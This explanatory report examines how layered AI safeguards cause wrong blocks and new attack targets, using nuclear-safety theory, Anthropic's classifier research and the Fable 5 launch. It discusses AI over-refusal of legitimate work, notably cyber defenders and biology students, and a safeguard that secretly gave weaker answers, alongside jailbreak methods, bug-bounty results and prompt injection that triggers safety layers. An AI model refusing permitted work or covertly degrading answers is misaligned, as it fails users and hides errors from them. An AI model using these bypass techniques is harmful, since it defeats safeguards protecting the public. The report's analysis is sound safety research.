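# How safety layers in AI systems create new failures and new targets for attack

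## What safety layers do and how a safeguard can cause harm

A safety layer is any component that developers add to an AI system to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Most of the systems discussed here are built around large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer the text they receive. A capable model will help with many tasks, including some dangerous ones, so companies that offer these models to the public usually run several layers at once.

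A safety layer can also block legitimate users, break down, or give attackers a new target. Engineers and social scientists who study nuclear plants and aircraft encountered these problems decades before language models existed, and much of the useful theory comes from their work.

### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant to find the dose at which two sedatives become lethal when combined and to email the figure to the night staff. The request is legitimate but sounds alarming.

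An input filter checks the request first. The simplest kind is a rule layer, which matches fixed patterns in the text and uses no model. A rule against the words "lethal dose" would block any request containing them, whoever sent it. Many developers instead use a guard model, a separate and often small model that labels the text safe or unsafe. Guard models commonly produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks the request.

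A request that gets past the filter reaches the main model, which developers have trained to decline certain requests. The same learned parameters produce both the refusals and the helpful answers. Trained refusal still counts as a safety layer, even though it isn't a separate component, because it does the same job as the filter and can err in the same ways.

If the model answers, an output classifier, often another guard model, examines the draft. It has more information than the input filter had because it can inspect the answer as well as the question.

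A separate safeguard, called a permission check, determines whether the assistant may send the email. An assistant that can send messages, run commands or edit files is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, and the check applies to each action it tries to take. The check might be a fixed list of permitted recipients, a person who clicks "approve", or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model that the developer uses to decide whether to allow a text or an action. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the check breaks down, for instance because the judge never replies. The system fails open if it sends the email anyway, and it fails closed if it stops the work.

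Each of these layers can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful input, output or action that the layer lets through. A wrong block, or false positive, is a harmless one that it stops. Blocking the pharmacist's question is a wrong block, while answering the identical question from a poisoner is a miss. A filter that has only the text cannot tell these two people apart at any threshold. More generally, lowering a layer's threshold reduces misses but increases wrong blocks. When a system regularly declines legitimate requests, the problem is called over-refusal.

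### Why misses multiply and wrong blocks add up

The usual argument for stacking layers is arithmetical. Let m be a layer's miss rate, the share of harmful requests that it lets through. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it, so if the layers err independently, a stack of n layers has a miss rate of

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests together miss 1 percent, and four miss one in ten thousand. Much of the appeal of layering is that four mediocre classifiers can replace a near-perfect one.

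Wrong blocks behave differently, because a harmless request gets through only if every layer passes it. Let b be the share of harmless requests that a layer stops. The stack as a whole then stops a share of

1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − bₙ)

When the rates are small, the combined rate of wrongful blocks is very nearly the sum of the layers' individual rates. Four layers that each wrongly block 2 percent of harmless users together block 7.8 percent. In this invented example, the second layer cuts the miss rate by 9 percentage points, the third by 0.9 and the fourth by 0.09, but each still raises the rate of wrongful blocks by almost 2 points.

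Multiplying the layers' miss rates assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. If they aren't independent, the first layer's miss rate has to be multiplied by the share of its misses that the second layer also misses. Two guard models that learned from the same examples may both do badly on the same odd phrasings. If the first misses 10 percent of harmful requests and the second misses 80 percent of those, the pair lets through 8 percent of harmful requests instead of 1 percent. Their wrong blocks may overlap as well, in which case the second layer blocks fewer additional legitimate requests than the sum of the two rates suggests, but it still adds little protection. Only measurement can show how far real layers depart from independence.

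### Perrow on safety devices

The arithmetic also assumes, though this is easier to overlook, that adding a layer never makes a system less safe. The American sociologist Charles Perrow rejected this assumption for a whole class of technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), which criticises Perrow, defines both. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It has tight coupling when a change in one part quickly alters the state of many others. In a system with both, small failures that would be harmless separately combine, and their effects spread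 before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these events system accidents. He also called them normal because they follow from the character of the system, however rarely they occur.

A safety device is one more part in such a system. It can fail in its own ways, and its connections to other parts create new interactions. It may also encourage people to run the system harder. Perrow concluded that the standard remedy of adding another backup or alarm can make accidents more likely, and that society should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

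Dulac and colleagues find his case against redundancy compelling but his conclusion too gloomy, because they think he considers only one kind of engineering fix. Designers can also remove a hazard, substitute a safer material or loosen the coupling between parts, and many of these measures make a system simpler. The equivalent for the pharmacist's assistant would be to leave the email tool unconnected, so that no judge is needed to monitor it.

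Dulac and colleagues also argue that an accident can happen without any component failing, so testing components one at a time may not reveal the risk. In the explanation they cite for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs and software both worked correctly. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software, following its specification, treated those signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

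### The Fermi 1 accident

In one of Perrow's examples, a safety device caused the kind of accident it was meant to contain. Fermi 1, near Newport in Michigan, was a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Breeder fuel is so highly enriched that after a meltdown it could collect into a critical mass and restart the chain reaction, as HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor* explains. The reactor's designers had to worry about this danger, which does not arise in ordinary water-cooled reactors.

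Late in the design, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, somebody pointed out that the metal panels at the bottom of the vessel might funnel molten fuel together in this way. Engineers added a conical flow guide to spread the fuel out and covered it with zirconium, which has a higher melting point than the steel underneath. The covering consisted of six triangular plates about a millimetre thick, each held down by three screws, according to the project's engineering report, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968).

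Two of the plates came loose. Lochbaum writes that in June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium leaving others, and that by August the gap had reached 40 to 47 percent. The staff moved four assemblies to new positions to check whether the temperature sensors were faulty, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15 percent of full power, radiation alarms sounded.

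According to *Fermi*, the official account from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel, two subassemblies started to melt, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. No abnormal release reached the environment. The reactor ran again three years and nine months later, so Dulac and colleagues are wrong to say that the accident disabled it permanently.

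The engineers took more than two years to find the cause. In March 1968 they pulled a crumpled plate out of the vessel, and tests reasonably confirmed that it could have caused the melting. Then they drained the sodium and found a second missing plate, which was flatter and broader. Costello (1969) judged it the likelier cause. Later calculations and experiments indicated that about 97 percent of the coolant flow through the two damaged assemblies had been blocked, according to Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*. He adds that nobody replaced the missing plates, because engineers had since decided that the accident the plates guarded against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible.

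Fermi 1 proves that a safeguard can cause the harm it exists to limit, but one case can't show how often that happens. It also supports Perrow less clearly than it first appears to. Lochbaum argues that a design reviewer could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. If so, the interaction was foreseeable, even though nobody foresaw it.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

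Perrow's argument is mainly about hardware. The political scientist Scott Sagan extended it to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials were hurrying to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards might make those sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

The first problem is common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together from one shared cause. Dulac and colleagues mention a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, a commentary on Sagan's article, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) recalls a pilot who refused to believe that all three of his engines were failing, because the odds against it were a million to one. Norman does not name the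 flight. Odds like those come from multiplying each engine's probability of failure, which is wrong when one mistake can affect every engine.

An added safeguard can also create a new danger. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* attributes two examples to Sagan: adding engines to an aircraft raises the chance that one explodes and brings it down, and adding guards raises the chance that one is an infiltrator.

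Shirking is the tendency of people to take less care when they know that others are checking too. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though he offers no evidence beyond that number. Software does not shirk, but the people around it can. For example, a manager who approves an agent's actions may read them less closely after learning that an LLM judge has already passed them.

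How much damage shirking does depends heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's illustrative model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal, instead assumes that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a proportion, either 15 percent or 5 percent. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails to stop it, the chances of stopping it are as follows.

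| Effect of each added guard on every guard | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

In the first row, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. In the last row, adding guards helps throughout. Bunn thinks proportional reductions are more plausible, since facilities around the world employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not see them collapse. He also describes effects in the opposite direction. Guards who expect to be outgunned say they would run, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. But neither he nor Sagan had data to show how adding guards actually changes security. Bunn concludes that Sagan shows the size of a guard force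 needs careful thought, but not that extra guards do harm. He proposed collecting results from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

Overcompensation, Sagan's remaining mechanism, is the habit of taking more risk because a protection is in place. It is also called risk compensation. Dulac and colleagues see it in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of the booster rockets, and managers were reassured by having a spare, but the failure of the primary ring caused the secondary to fail too. This mechanism has the least support from modelling. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards and found support for common-mode failure and shirking, but not for overcompensation. A simulation's results depend on its author's assumptions about how people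 react, so evidence of how developers actually behave would be stronger.

Norman adds that when security gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. A safety layer that keeps wrongly blocking honest work may likewise end up switched off, and its stated miss rate would then no longer apply.

Redundancy nevertheless has a good record in some industries. Lochbaum notes, in a companion piece on an earlier reactor, that a single fault in a nuclear plant, even a bad one, seldom becomes an accident, because diesel generators start when outside power fails and spare pumps take over from broken ones. Dulac and colleagues grant that redundancy can work in fairly simple, loosely coupled and well-understood systems.

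### Four questions for any layer

The miss rate of an AI safety layer is not enough to tell whether the layer resembles the spare pump or the zirconium plate. Four questions cover most of the other details that matter.

The average rate at which a safety layer wrongly blocks people can hide a higher rate for groups, such as pharmacists, whose ordinary work looks like what the layer is meant to stop.

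The Fermi plates came loose by accident, but someone could trigger an AI safety layer on purpose, because the layer responds to text and strangers write much of the text that an agent reads. Prompt injection is the practice of hiding instructions or trigger text in material that a model reads as data, such as a web page or a file. An attacker who can set off a safety layer this way can use it to stop somebody else's work.

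The multiplication argument holds only to the extent that the layer and the model share no weaknesses. Attackers make a shared weakness worse than chance would, because they look for inputs that get past everything at once. Bunn makes the same point about guards, who face intelligent opponents, while safety engineers mostly face random faults and honest mistakes.

A safety layer can also lead its owners to take more risks. If a developer gives an agent wider permissions because a judge now monitors it, the added risk cancels some of the safety the judge provided, and may leave the system less safe than it was before.

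## Anthropic's classifiers: what they stopped and whom they blocked

The best public evidence that a safety layer can do more good than harm comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It has published two rounds of tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models meant to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The later versions stopped most attacks with little disruption to ordinary users. In June 2026 Anthropic relied on a much broader set of classifiers to release a far more capable model to the public, and these also blocked many people who asked harmless questions.

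### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the chemical-weapons example that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give in *Constitutional Classifiers*, purifying restricted chemicals is on the blocked list, while explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications are on the allowed list. They found the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusal.

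The researchers turned the rules into training data by prompting a language model with no refusal training to write questions and answers in every category, harmful and harmless. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, used a model to invent new attacks, and added more harmless text. Then they trained language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

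The 2025 system had one classifier for the main model's input and another for its output. After each token (a word or piece of a word) that the main model wrote, the output classifier scored how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. If the score crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. The main model was still trained to refuse harmful requests, so such a request had to get past three layers.

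### The tests of 2025

A jailbreak is a prompt written to bypass a model's safety layers. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. They worried most about novices, for whom a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong.

Anthropic tested two quite different systems. The prototype faced human attackers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unrestricted model's answers. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking it (plausibly 3,200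 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that the unrestricted model gave.

But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The bounty showed that very strict classifiers can hold off determined attackers for a long time, but it didn't show whether classifiers lenient enough for commercial use can do the same.

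One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first, but it was caused by an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. Without safety training, 16 percent of the prompts succeeded. This figure was low probably because attackers had watered down their questions to get past the safeguards. Trained refusals reduced it to 14 percent, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier thus stopped three-quarters of what had got past the other two layers.

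For the second system, the researchers built classifiers that needed less computing, had a longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. They tested these with automated attacks, including 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. Attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against trained refusals alone and less than 5 percent of the time with the classifiers added. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system needed 23.7 percent more computing.

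That is a good tradeoff, with some qualifications. No bounty hunters had attacked this version. Its wrongful blocks were more noticeable on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same method to the full range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of production traffic, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone. Anthropic has since replaced both the classifiers and the models they protected, so these figures don't describe its current systems.

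### A cheaper design

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the older design, both of which arose because each classifier checked only part of the conversation. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't detect it. They could also get the main model to answer in disguised language that the output classifier couldn't decode without the question.

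One of these tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. An attacker who used such tricks to beat the classifiers was therefore likely to get worse answers. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a trick that worsened the answers less.

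Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50% more computing power to run than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce that, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges more often, because its mistakes use extra computing time but don't block anyone by themselves.

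In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. It applies a simple formula to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs below, where a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

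| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of compute, but its gain in protection is less certain because the evidence comes from very few events. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. They would have found between three and four at the older design's rate, and one or two at the cascade's rate, so luck could account for much of the difference. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty payments between rounds.

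Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for either the cascade or the final system. Expert attackers working outside the programme did find one for the cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore some evidence that one is hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

The refusal figures also need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

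The results help show whether layers fail independently. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, as expected if the probe and classifier miss fewer of the same attacks. This suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another of the same kind.

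### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company launched two versions of a successor, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which its launch post describes as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to approved partners with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Fable 5 went to everybody with the safeguards on. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, so the launch may be a case of risk compensation.

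Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. It estimated they would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions.

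This hand-over makes a wrong block much less of a problem for the user, who still gets an answer from a good model. According to the system card, the report on safety tests that Anthropic (2026) publishes with each major model, the hand-over was automatic in the web, desktop and mobile apps. But developers who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal by default, with a reason, and had to set up the hand-over themselves.

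Anthropic's evidence that the classifiers worked is fairly strong. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner sent it, even when the partner combined them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, and Anthropic expects that nobody can rule such jailbreaks out entirely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

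### Harmless biology

Much of the wrongful blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A disguised harmful request then has to look clearly innocent to get through, and many successful jailbreaks reach only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

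Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with a margin wide enough to block almost all biology queries. The company's stated reason was that the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. For example, scientists who make live vaccines must grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

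An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows the effect on an ordinary user. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set and gave them to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and also to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43. The blocked questions were spread very unevenly across subjects.

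| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about giraffes and natural selection. In this tool a block appeared as an error and no other model took over, so a single biology question could halt a longer automated job. The sample is small and not random, because the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate for such questions were much below 80 percent. The tester thought the classifier had failed to distinguish school biology from dangerous research. Given Anthropic's later explanation, the classifier was probably roughly following its rules, which were very broad.

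Working researchers encountered the same classifiers. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which cites the research scientist Mike Famulare, reports complaints that the classifiers could block the first message of a session. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how often that happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

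The classifiers were supposed to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but they also made it harder for outsiders to find out what Fable 5 could do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it passed 100 percent of prompts to Opus 4.8. A published score for Fable 5 could therefore be partly or wholly a score for Opus 4.8.

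The best defence of the launch is that users had no better option. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic would not have released the model without its classifiers, so users would have had Opus in every session instead of being sent to it in 5 percent of them. Anthropic similarly argues that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is persuasive for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Biologists gained little from the release, but those using the apps also lost little, because they still got Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model the day before.

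### Why 0.05 percent and 5 percent are not rival figures

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the classifiers became a hundred times worse between laboratory testing and launch.

Cunningham and colleagues counted the share of queries refused, while Anthropic's launch estimate was for sessions in which a classifier triggered at least once. A session can contain many queries. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05 percent of queries at random, and suppose that every session has 100 queries (an invented number). The share of sessions with at least one flag is then

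1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

So the same classifier could produce both figures. Real flags cluster in the sessions of people who work on sensitive subjects rather than occurring at random, which would make the share of sessions with a flag lower than this. But the unit of counting alone could explain much of the gap.

The two systems also covered different subjects. The laboratory classifiers screened for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which few people ask about. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, which students, doctors and programmers ask about all the time. Each added subject brings its own wrong blocks, which accumulate just as those from separate layers do. Anthropic had also set the laboratory system's thresholds to keep refusals low, but set Fable 5's to keep misses low.

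Both figures include any real misuse that the classifiers caught, so neither is a true rate of wrong blocks. Both are also poor guides to how often the classifiers divert a particular group. If 3 percent (again an invented number) of all sessions concerned biology and the classifiers diverted every one, the total could stay below 5 percent even though a biologist would be diverted every time. The exam test is skewed in the opposite direction. The tester picked subjects close to the forbidden ones, so its 36 percent is not an estimate for the average user.

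### When almost everyone is innocent

Even an accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it triggers if misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, if 1 session in 100,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches 95 percent of misuse while flagging 1 percent of legitimate sessions, it will flag about 1,050 legitimate sessions for every misuse session it catches.

Ten million sessions would then include 100 cases of misuse, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1 percent of the 9,999,900 legitimate sessions, which is 99,999. Only 95 of the 100,094 flags would be correct, or about 1 in 1,000. In general, if r is the share of sessions that are misuse, c the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, the chance that a flag is correct is

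rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

This result depends far more on how many innocent people the classifier flags than on how much misuse it catches. Even if it caught all 100 cases, only about one in 1,000 flags would be correct.

| Legitimate sessions flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,995 | 95 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 99,999 | 95 | about 1 in 1,000 |
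| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | about 1 in 54 |

The classifier can still be useful. In the example, it stops 95 of 100 cases of misuse and makes about 1,050 wrong blocks for each case it stops. Most people would accept that ratio if the misuse were an attempt to build a biological weapon and a wrong block meant getting an answer from a slightly weaker model. They might not accept it if each flag led to a suspended account or a report to the police, because nearly everyone punished would be innocent. A persistent attacker can also try again in a new session, so the catch rate per session overstates the protection against such an attacker.

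### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had one more safeguard at launch, aimed at people building the most advanced AI models. According to the system card, Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not take matching precautions. When the system detected such work, it gave a weaker answer without telling the user, instead of refusing or handing the request over, as Goldman reported from a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

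Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the practice appalling and anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it would not even slow the technology, because Anthropic, then the leading developer, would keep using its own best model for the same work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, thought "secret sabotage" would strengthen the suspicion that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

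Anthropic backed down and apologised the next day. From that week, flagged requests went visibly to Opus 4.8 like the others. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the company said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits. It said an invisible one could be narrower and released sooner, with very few wrong blocks. A spokesperson warned that users might now see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

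Attackers who probe a layer will find it harder to get round if they cannot tell when it has triggered, but secrecy also hides the layer's mistakes. People who see that they were wrongly blocked can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, which is one way for a developer to discover its errors, whereas people who get a silently weakened answer may believe it. The figure of 0.03 percent is less reassuring than it looks, since it was the developer's own estimate and the people affected had no way of knowing that they should dispute it.

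### Why the model disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Moon (2026) reported in the Engadget article *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government cited national security. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

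By Anthropic's account, the suspension resulted from a bypass of the classifiers and was unrelated to the complaints about wrong blocks. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In its 30 June post, the company said the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

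Anthropic played down the finding. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The bypass had allowed a borderline behaviour that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, the company also objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow jailbreak.

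This account comes from an interested party, and this section does not quote the government. If the account is right, the episode shows a weakness of wide safety margins. When a developer forbids a large amount of harmless work, people can break many of its rules without doing harm, but each breach may look to an outsider like proof that the safeguards have failed. In this case, the response to one breach cut off every user, including the cyber defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5.

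To get the model reinstated, Anthropic trained another classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The benchmarking group BridgeMind claimed that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 after the suspension because so many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports the claim and notes that nobody has independently verified it.

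Anthropic has since narrowed some of the classifiers. In August it rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. It reported that in its own tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or study for an exam. The company conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

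For Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and said the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. But it now allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of task at the centre of the Amazon report.

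## Cyber defenders refused by the models they rely on

Over-refusal becomes a safety problem when the people refused are trying to prevent harm. This happens often in computer security, because defenders work with attackers' material. As Campbell (2026) points out in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, defenders take malicious software apart to learn what it does, study exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in) to judge how far the damage could spread, and scan their own networks for weaknesses.

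Suppose an administrator finds an unfamiliar script on a hospital server and asks a model how the script restarts after a reboot. An attacker could ask the same question. Refusing to answer would deny an attacker some help, but it would also delay the administrator while the script keeps running, and any extra damage during that delay would be a harm caused by the safety layer.

### Requests from a security competition

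*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The students wrote the requests under time pressure, and every request had a legitimate purpose. Campbell works at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

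The researchers tested three models from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, refused 6.6 percent. Each request seems to have gone to only one model, so differences between the requests could explain part of the variation in refusal rates.

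The overall refusal rate was 12.2 percent (291 requests). Campbell's summary calls these outright refusals, but the paper's count also includes answers that referred the student to a professional and answers too vague to act on. The rate varied widely by task.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
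| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (reading a system's records of its own activity) | 0% |

The researchers also searched the requests for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained any of these words and 11.2 percent of the rest, a 2.72-fold difference.

But those percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained a listed word, and that the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, about seven in eight of the total, were for requests with none of those words. Attack vocabulary made a refusal much more likely, but it can't explain most of the refusals in the study.

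Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each program by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. One given only whether the request contained an attack word or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. The researchers infer that the models react to a request's overall resemblance to harmful requests. If so, defenders can't solve the problem by avoiding a few words, because their work itself resembles an attack.

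### Telling the model that you are allowed

Some students told the models that they were on the "blue team", the usual name for defenders, or taking part in an authorised competition. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests with either claim and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the claim but keep the technical content, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

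Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or they may have learned to distrust justifications because attackers often use false ones in jailbreaks. Some distrust is reasonable, since an attacker can claim to be on the blue team as easily as a student can.

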